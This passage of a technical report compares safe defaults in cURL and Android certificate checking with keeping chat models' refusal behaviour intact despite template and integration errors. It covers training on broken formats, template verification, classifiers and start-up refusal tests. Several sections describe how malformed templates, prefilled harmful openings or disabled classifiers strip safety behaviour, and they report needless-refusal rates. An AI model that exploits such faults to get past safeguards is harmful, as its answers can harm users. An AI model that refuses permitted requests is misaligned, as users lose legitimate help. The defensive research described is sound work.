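Safe defaults have strong support because many programmers never change a setting. In August 2002, when cURL checked certificates only when asked, a contributor argued that people almost never choose to turn security on. Stenberg (2002) replied that he was slowly coming to agree, and cURL has checked certificates by default since that October. The Android results show the same effect in Google's advertising library AdMob, one of the apps' most common components. AdMob used the system's default starting value for encryption, which was random and safe, but it had to supply its own key, and its programmers wrote a fixed one into the code.

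People can still change a safe default. Stenberg's *disabling cert checks* (2025) describes two GitHub searches for code that turns off cURL's signature check. The first found about 140,000 repositories, and the second found 153,000 further matches. A year later, the second search returned 181,000. Some of this code is harmless, for instance because it runs only in tests, but the same mistake caused security flaws in Google's Nest devices and an online office suite in 2024.

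People often turn off the certificate check because it interrupts their work. A test server may have a different name from the real one, so the check fails, and disabling it is quicker than getting a proper certificate. The change then stays in the code when the product ships. Similarly, Meta stopped recommending Llama 2's safety prompt as a default after users complained about needless refusals. A protective default is more likely to last if it rarely blocks legitimate work.

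Google tried to make custom certificate checks safer by letting Android developers adjust them in a settings file instead of writing their own code. Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021) examined 99,212 of these files from more than 1.3 million apps in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*. Nearly 89% of the apps with custom settings were less secure than if they had kept the defaults. The file format prevented some programming errors, but it also made it easy to weaken protection.

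Removing a dangerous value that looks harmless works better against accidents. Since cURL 7.28.1, nobody can switch off the name check by writing "true". Nobody seems to have counted the affected programs before and after, but the change eliminates this mistake wherever people install it. It can't prevent people from deliberately choosing an unsafe setting. cURL's command-line tool has an option clearly named "insecure", and Stenberg's *curl ootw* (2020) still warns that it easily ends up in finished products.

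A warning or error helps most if it also tells the programmer what to do. An error without such help may just lead people to disable the check. Before 2012, cURL printed a warning when a name didn't match and the setting was 1, but it let the connection through. Python's documentation warned in a bright pink box that its standard web library didn't check certificates, and high-security applications used it anyway. In an experiment with 53 experienced Python developers, PyCrypto warned them about insecure code as they ran it and offered a secure replacement to copy, and 73% of those who saw the warnings fixed their code.

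Good examples are easy to provide, but they need to include the reasons behind the code. The documentation for cryptography.io included an example with a random value but didn't explain why it had to be random, and several participants in Acar and colleagues' study replaced it with a fixed one. Complete documentation helped PyCrypto's users write working code, but it did not make that code secure.

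Automatic checks can find mistakes in thousands of programs, as CryptoLint did, but someone has to act on the results. Google announced that its store would block apps with unsafe certificate checks. When Oltrogge and colleagues tried to publish such apps, the store did not reliably stop them. They also found vulnerable code in 5,511 of 15,000 recently published apps (37%). The 2012 figure was 8%, but the two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference doesn't show that apps got worse. Still, almost a decade of countermeasures had apparently not solved the problem. A-SIT's *Automatic Detection and Mitigation of Crypto API Misuse in Android Applications* (2021) reached the same conclusion, though it was also proposing its own remedy.

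One badly written component can also weaken or remove a security check for a whole app. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) found that code in popular Android apps often replaces the app's standard certificate check with a faulty one, or with none. This affects every connection the app makes, including those made by correctly written components. Testing each component separately would miss the problem, much as separate tests of vLLM and Kimi K2's template function would have missed the lost generation prompt.

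### Where refusal differs from certificate checking

Published rules determine whether a program should accept a connection, given a certificate, a server name and a list of trusted authorities. Accepting a single forged certificate proves that the program is faulty, so Georgiev and colleagues could expose a broken program with three certificates.

One harmful answer from a chat model proves much less, because even a correctly deployed model sometimes gives one. If it answers 5% of harmful requests harmfully, a test with 50 such requests has a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A tester therefore has to compare the rate of harmful answers with the normal rate for that model, which varies between models. In the ChatBug tests, Mistral 7B's normal rate was high enough that it would have indicated a serious problem in Llama 3.

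Refusal is also partly a matter of judgement. A hospital may reasonably want a model to discuss lethal doses, while a school may not, so a lower refusal rate isn't always a fault. Nearly everyone accepts that software should check certificates, and that rule has fewer legitimate exceptions. A reader of Stenberg's 2025 post described one, a device with no list of trusted authorities, whose makers had to turn the checks off.

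The prompt format is much closer to the certificate case. For a given list of messages and settings, the developer's template produces one sequence of tokens, and software can test whether a deployment produces the same one. The lessons about defaults, dangerous values and errors therefore apply more directly to the format than to refusal. Even a match wouldn't guarantee refusal, since Lyu and colleagues' models lost much of their refusal behaviour when training and serving used the same template.

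Certificate checking is also easier because all websites follow a common standard, so one library can check every certificate, whereas each family of chat models has its own template. But a program that skips its certificate check works perfectly in ordinary use, while a missing template often makes a model's answers somewhat worse, so an attentive deployer has some chance of noticing the fault.

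### Misused machine-learning interfaces

Other machine-learning systems offer a closer comparison to chat models, because they also return plausible output when used wrongly. In *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2021) read the code of 360 open-source applications that used Google's or Amazon's services for tasks such as recognising images, speech and text. About 70% of the applications contained at least one misuse that made them less accurate, slower or more expensive to run.

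Some of these programmers misread the services' output. Google's sentiment analysis service, for instance, returns a score from negative to positive and a separate number for the strength of feeling. A score near zero can mean that a text is neutral, or that it contains strong praise and strong complaints that cancel out. An application that ignores the second number treats both kinds of text as neutral. The program doesn't crash, and most of its results look sensible.

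The 70% figure suggests that mistakes of this kind are common even when the provider runs the model and the programmer only has to send a request and read the reply. Shao and colleagues found defects in language-model applications that fit the same pattern. The figure isn't an estimate of how many chat deployments lose safety behaviour, because it includes mistakes that waste time and money, and few of the applications had any safety behaviour to lose.

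Tools made for ordinary software may not catch such mistakes. In *Demystifying and Detecting Misuses of Deep Learning APIs*, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 891 misuses of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main neural-network libraries, from the histories of popular projects. A leading detector of API misuse was ineffective on them. Wan and colleagues had more success with checkers written for the specific mistakes they had seen, which found misuses in hundreds more applications.

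Safe defaults can help here too. Some neural networks are trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and a PyTorch programmer has to turn dropout off before using the finished model. If they forget, the model still produces answers, but they are less accurate and vary randomly. Hugging Face's Transformers library turns dropout off automatically when it loads a trained model, so programmers who only want answers don't have to remember to do it.

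## Ways to make safety survive integration errors

Developers and deployers can protect refusal behaviour by training it into the model's weights, building protections into the software that constructs the prompt, adding separate safeguards around the model, or running a test before users get access. Protection in the weights is included wherever the model is deployed, but it depends on how well training generalises to faults nobody foresaw. Prompt-building software can rule out a particular fault completely, but only for people who use that software.

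### Training on broken formats

Developers can include faulty formats in safety training. Jiang and colleagues tried this on Vicuna 7B. They added harmful requests in altered formats to a dataset, fine-tuned the model on 60% of the dataset and tested it on the rest. They also tried two methods that don't change the model's weights: Self-Reminder, a safety prompt, and SafeDecoding, which makes unsafe answers less likely during generation. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge rated harmful and the score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in multi-turn conversations out of 10. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

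| Defence | No template | ChatML | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 16.3% | 2.7% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 3.3% | 5.93 |
| Training for 5 epochs | 2.6% | 33.3% | 6.15 |
| Training for 20 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.02 |

After five epochs of training, Vicuna refused almost every request without a template but still gave harmful answers to a third of those in ChatML, so learning to refuse in one wrong format evidently did little to make it refuse in another. Twenty epochs reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero in both cases, but the MT-Bench score fell from about that of Llama 2's 70B chat model to below that of its 7B version. The two methods that did not change the weights also lowered the score, and neither solved the problem of the missing template.

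The zero results apply to one model and to the kinds of fault it was trained on. A trailing space or a half-complete template might still remove the safety behaviour, and nobody can list every mistake in advance.

*DeShortcut-Align*, published in September 2026, describes a method that needs no such list. During training, the model processes each example twice, once normally and once with a mask that stops it from attending to the template's tokens. In the masked pass it has to produce the safe answer from the request alone. If *X* is the full input, *X*<sub>hidden</sub> the masked version and *y* the safe answer, supervised training minimises

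−log *p*(*y* | *X*) − α log *p*(*y* | *X*<sub>hidden</sub>),

where α, normally 0.5, sets the weight of the masked pass. The full method also adds harmless requests that contain alarming words such as "exploit", paired with helpful answers, to reduce needless refusals.

On a 7B reasoning model, the full method cut the average loss of safety without the template from 12.8 percentage points to 3.6. This reduction does not by itself show that the model became safer without the template, because the gap also shrinks if the model becomes less safe with it. The next table shows how often the same model responded safely to harmful requests without the template, and how often it refused harmless requests in normal use.

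| Training | WildJailbreak | StrongReject | WildChat | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 48.7% |
| With hidden template | 80.8% | 94.1% | 83.8% | 48.0% |
| With hidden template and harmless examples | 76.8% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 33.7% |

Hiding the template improved safety on all three test sets. Adding the harmless examples reduced needless refusals but also undid some of that improvement, and on two of the sets the full method was slightly less safe than standard training.

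The results for Qwen3 4B depended on the type of training. With supervised training, the gap fell only from 15.8 to 12.9 points, and without its template the model was less safe on every test set than it was after standard training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model generates itself, worked much better. It cut the gap from 13.5 to 5.4 points and raised the rate of safe responses to WildChat requests without the template from 72.2% to 89.5%. The method seems promising, but a developer who adopts it should check the absolute rates as well as the gap. The masked pass also adds computation to training, and the tests covered a missing template but not another model's template or a stray space.

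### Training beyond the first few words

Another approach makes the model better at recovering from a bad start, whatever caused it. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which ordinary safety training lacks. A model trained this way might write "1." after a trailing space and still stop before the list became dangerous.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tests how far into an answer this protection reaches. Given the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. A version trained to recover refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, and was no more likely to refuse safe requests that merely look unsafe. The protection was stronger near the start of an answer, where a formatting fault would do its damage. But these tests supplied the harmful opening directly and kept the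 template intact, so the benefit for integration errors is still a guess.

Later training can also undo any of this work. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of restoring refusal in models fine-tuned on contaminated data. In one experiment, they used each method to repair a Llama 2 7B that had learned to write database queries, using the model's chat template for the repair. When tested in the same template, the five repaired versions gave harmful answers to between 2.4% and 30.9% of requests. When tested in a minimal template, the rates were between 19.7% and 42.3%.

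The researchers' own method, the best of the five, trains the damaged model to imitate the original chat model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on database tasks. The repaired model's rate in the minimal template was 19.7%, close to the original Llama 2's 18.6%. The repair restored roughly the model's original safety, along with its weakness in unfamiliar formats.

Correct formatting can't repair damaged weights either. Budathoki and colleagues used the chat template to train small models on larger models' output, and the small models became more harmful. This happened in all three model families, whether or not the models were served with the template, so a deployer who fixed the serving format would still have a less safe model than the original.

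### Software that builds the prompt or stops

Programmers can't mistype markers that software inserts for them. Hugging Face's Transformers library converts a list of messages directly into tokens, which also avoids the duplicated start token. Its text-generation pipeline adds the generation prompt by default. The library returns an error if a programmer sets it both to start a new answer and to continue the previous one. These protections add almost no computation at run time and don't affect the quality of the answers.

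The library used to fall back on a default template for each model family. Since version 4.44, formatting a chat for a model without a template raises an error, and the user has to supply the template.

The change made a silent fault visible, so people could ask about it. In the Hugging Face forum thread *As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed*, John6666 (2025) answered one such question with a link to vLLM's instructions for chat templates. Under the old behaviour, the person asking might have had a chatbot that worked but used the wrong format, and no reason to ask.

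People may try to get past an error like this without fixing its cause, as they do with failed certificate checks. A user in a hurry can copy a template from a similar model, and the program will start. The error message would help more if it pointed to the developer's template for that exact model.

Software should also fail closed when it doesn't recognise a setting. vLLM silently discarded the argument that adds Kimi K2's generation prompt, and an error at that point would have exposed the fault on the first request. The main drawback is that stricter software will sometimes stop a deployment that would have worked, but this usually matters little for a chatbot that has not yet opened to the public.

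None of this helps if the template file itself is wrong, because the library will apply a bad template correctly every time.

### Checking where a template came from

A deployer can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a small program that does this for GGUF files. It computes a digest of each template, a short code that changes if any character does, and lists the lines that differ. It also returns a failure code when the templates don't match, so a company can set its release process to stop automatically. The same comparison can reveal malicious changes, which Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag in the researchers' tests.

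The check is easy to run, but it produces false alarms because any edit to a template would count as a mismatch, and companies have legitimate reasons to make edits, such as adding their own system prompts or changing how roles work. A company could approve its own edited version and compare later copies with that.

Signatures would make the comparison easier to trust. A developer could sign the template and its weights together, and the engine could verify the signature before loading either. Ordinary software has established standards for tracing a program to its source, but Fogel and colleagues note that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of who changed them.

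A signature proves who made a template but doesn't prove that the template is correct. Moonshot's early Kimi K2 templates contained mistakes, and a signature would still have verified them as Moonshot's. Each template therefore also needs a version number, and its developer needs a way to announce that an old version is obsolete. A host such as Cerebras or DeepInfra could then see that its Llama template was out of date and decide whether to keep it.

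Comparing the final tokens would catch more errors than comparing files. A developer could publish a dozen sample conversations with the token IDs each should produce, and an engine could check that it produces the same IDs before accepting requests. This check would expose a trailing space, a duplicated start token, a lost generation prompt or a discarded system message, even if the template file was correct. Values that change, such as the date in gpt-oss's system message, would need to be fixed for the test.

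A match would still leave the deployer's own system prompt and the effects of fine-tuning untested.

### Safety text inside the template

A developer can put safety instructions in the template, so that they reach the model with every request even if an application omits its safety prompt. Fogel and colleagues tried this on seven open models with 100 requests that internet users had written to get around refusals. Besides adding the instructions, their template removed any role markers from the user's message and labelled the message as untrusted.

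Combining this template with a safety prompt raised the refusal rate by an average of 12.5 percentage points across the seven models. The average rate was about 61% with neither, 67% with the safety prompt alone, 69% with the template alone and 73% with both.

Individual models differed a good deal from the averages. Llama 3.1 70B refused 73% of the requests with the prompt, 70% with the template and only 63% with both. With 100 requests per test, chance alone can produce differences of several points, so the ranking of these three setups for any single model is doubtful. The models refused almost none of the harmless requests, but those were ordinary reading-comprehension questions, which even a cautious model is unlikely to refuse.

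Safety text in the template protects against a forgotten system prompt. It doesn't help when the engine drops or replaces the template, because the safety text is lost along with the markers. It could also backfire in fine-tuning, because people who use the same template for training and serving would include the safety text both times, which Pure Tuning, Safe Testing is meant to avoid. A developer who builds safety text into a template should probably also publish a version without it for fine-tuning.

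### Classifiers and add-on networks

A separate classifier can block harmful requests or answers even when the chat model's prompt is malformed. If the application sends the user's words directly to the classifier, a template missing from the chat model's prompt doesn't affect it. This independence is its main advantage over remedies that rely on the chat model's own refusals.

But classifiers also make mistakes. In *Any-Depth Alignment*'s tests, the 12B version of Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% of long harmful answers. It also blocked 6.7% of a set of programming tasks and 13.2% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU, which is too many for a school homework assistant.

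The deployer also has to run a second model, the classifier. If the classifier checks only finished answers, users either wait longer or may see harmful text before it is blocked. Jiang and colleagues cite delays and false alarms as the reasons companies use such filters less often than other methods.

HyperSafe, the add-on network from Aliev and colleagues, is much smaller. It adds 3% to 4% to the size of a 7B or 8B model and is meant for models that have lost refusals in fine-tuning. Setting it up for a newly fine-tuned model takes three steps:

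1. The deployer runs about 50 ordinary prompts from the model's field of use and records the average internal values at each layer.
2. A second network, which the researchers trained on 18 other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, converts these values into the weights of a small classifier.
3. The classifier runs beside the fine-tuned model and gives each incoming prompt a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Prompts above the threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

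Average harmful-response rates fell from 19–31% to below 1% for versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B that the second network had never seen. Average task accuracy fell by less than one point, though Llama 3 lost 3.5 points on news classification. On AdvBench, Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of harmful requests and HyperSafe missed none. With only 10 setup prompts instead of 50, HyperSafe blocked too many harmless requests, so a careless setup would mainly make the model less useful.

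These results came from models in their normal formats. A wrong template changes the chat model's internal values, which HyperSafe reads, so the fault that weakens refusal could also cause errors in HyperSafe. A classifier that reads plain text doesn't have this weakness.

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a safeguard that depends even more directly on the format. At intervals during an answer, the software inserts the assistant header and uses a simple classifier on the model's internal values to decide whether to stop. This gave close to 100% refusal even after 2,500 tokens of harmful text. Since the software inserts the header itself, the safeguard might help when the original template is missing. But someone has to configure the right header for each model, and many integration errors happen at that step.

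Any add-on can also be missing or switched off. A host that downloads only the weights won't get HyperSafe, and a classifier can be off for months, as Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were for its contractors' conversations. The application should stop answering if its classifier returns no result, because otherwise it would treat a crashed classifier like one that had approved everything.

### A refusal check at start-up

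An application could also check that its model refuses harmful requests before it opens to users. In a hypothetical design with made-up numbers, the application sends 20 plainly harmful requests each time it starts, through the same path that users' messages will take. If the model refuses fewer than 18, the application doesn't open to users.

Suppose the model refuses each request independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes is the sum of the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 refusals:

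*P*(pass) = 190*p*<sup>18</sup>(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*<sup>19</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>20</sup>.

The number 190 counts the ways to choose two requests that the model fails to refuse, and 20 counts the ways to choose one. For a model that refuses 90% of the time, the three terms are 0.285, 0.270 and 0.122, which add up to 0.677. The table compares this check with a longer one that requires 96 refusals out of 100 requests.

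| Model's true refusal rate | Passes with 20 requests | Passes with 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 68% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 0.4% | almost never |

The short check works well for large faults. A healthy model that refuses 99% of the time fails the check by chance about once in 1,000 starts, and a model that has dropped to 60% passes about once in 280. But a model that refuses only 90% of the time passes two times out of three, even though it fails to refuse ten times as many requests as the healthy one. Using fewer requests would save a few seconds but miss more of these models, while using 100 would catch nearly all of them.

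A check of 20 requests can't reliably detect some real faults. In ChatBug, Llama 2 7B without its template refused about 83% of requests, as measured by refusal phrases. A model with that refusal rate would pass the 20-request check 31% of the time and the longer check less than 0.01% of the time.

The threshold also has to suit the model's normal refusal rate. At its refusal rate in ChatBug, Mistral 7B would fail the short check about nine times out of ten even with its correct template.

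The binomial calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is only roughly true because requests on similar subjects tend to succeed or fail together. If the software always picks the most probable token, repeating the same 20 requests gives the same result at every start and adds no information. In that case it is better to store the correct setup's answer to each request and compare each new answer with the stored one.

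The requests must also go through the finished application, including its system prompt and any template it puts around the user's message, because a model can pass in one template and fail in another, as Guo and colleagues' repaired models did. The check should include a few harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

A start-up check won't detect later changes. xAI's old instructions reached Grok while the service was already running, so the check would also have to run after every change to the prompt, the engine or the model. Even then, it would detect only a loss of refusal in the subjects it covers. A homework assistant could pass by refusing every test question about weapons and still give dangerous advice about medicines.

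### Who should be responsible

Several parties could have prevented most of the faults in the earlier cases, so it seems sensible to give each task to whoever can do it most easily and can see whether it has worked.

| Task | Best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the exact format and sample tokens | Developer | Knows what the model saw in training |
| Stop when the template is missing | Library author | One change protects every user who updates |
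| Compare live output with the developer's | Host | Can see the final tokens, which customers usually can't |
| Test refusals after fine-tuning | Whoever fine-tuned the model | Knows what changed and still has the original for comparison |
| Keep the safety prompt and test the whole application | Deployer | Decides what the application is for and who uses it |

The case for making deployers responsible is that they choose the model, profit from the application and know their users. Library authors can't decide for them which requests an application should refuse. But many deployers are small, and even a skilled one can't inspect a prompt that the host builds and doesn't show them. A rule that made deployers solely responsible would mostly affect people who can't find the fault.

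Hosts have fewer excuses because they charge for running the model correctly, employ engineers who can read a token sequence, and serve many customers with one setup. Fogel and colleagues extend the same argument to the sites that distribute model files, because model providers aren't the only ones who handle templates. Hosts can object that they don't write the templates and often have only hours to prepare for a new release. That is a good reason for developers to give them early access, but a weaker reason to leave a known fault in place.

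Library authors can prevent the most mistakes per hour of work, as the changes to cURL and Transformers show. But many are volunteers who give their code away without promising that it suits any particular use, and legal liability might lead some of them to stop sharing it. It seems more reasonable to expect safe defaults and clear errors from them than to hold them responsible for every chatbot that uses their code.

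Developers have the strongest duty to inform, because everyone else depends on what they publish. Lin and colleagues found that training formats were often poorly documented. Deployers can't reproduce an undocumented format, and even careful ones will repeat the developer's mistake if they follow an incorrect guide, such as OpenAI's first guide to harmony. Although developers can't control what others do with open weights, they can state which format, system prompt and filters they used when they measured safety.

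European law already requires part of this. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has obliged developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build those models into their own systems enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the format of inputs and outputs, the relevant software versions, and the instructions and tools needed for integration. It doesn't mention chat templates, but a description of the input format would probably be incomplete without the template.

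The law doesn't always require this documentation where these errors are most likely. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Customers of closed models therefore have a clearer right to integration instructions than people who download a small open model, even though closed-model developers normally build the prompt for their customers and people using open models have to get the template right themselves.
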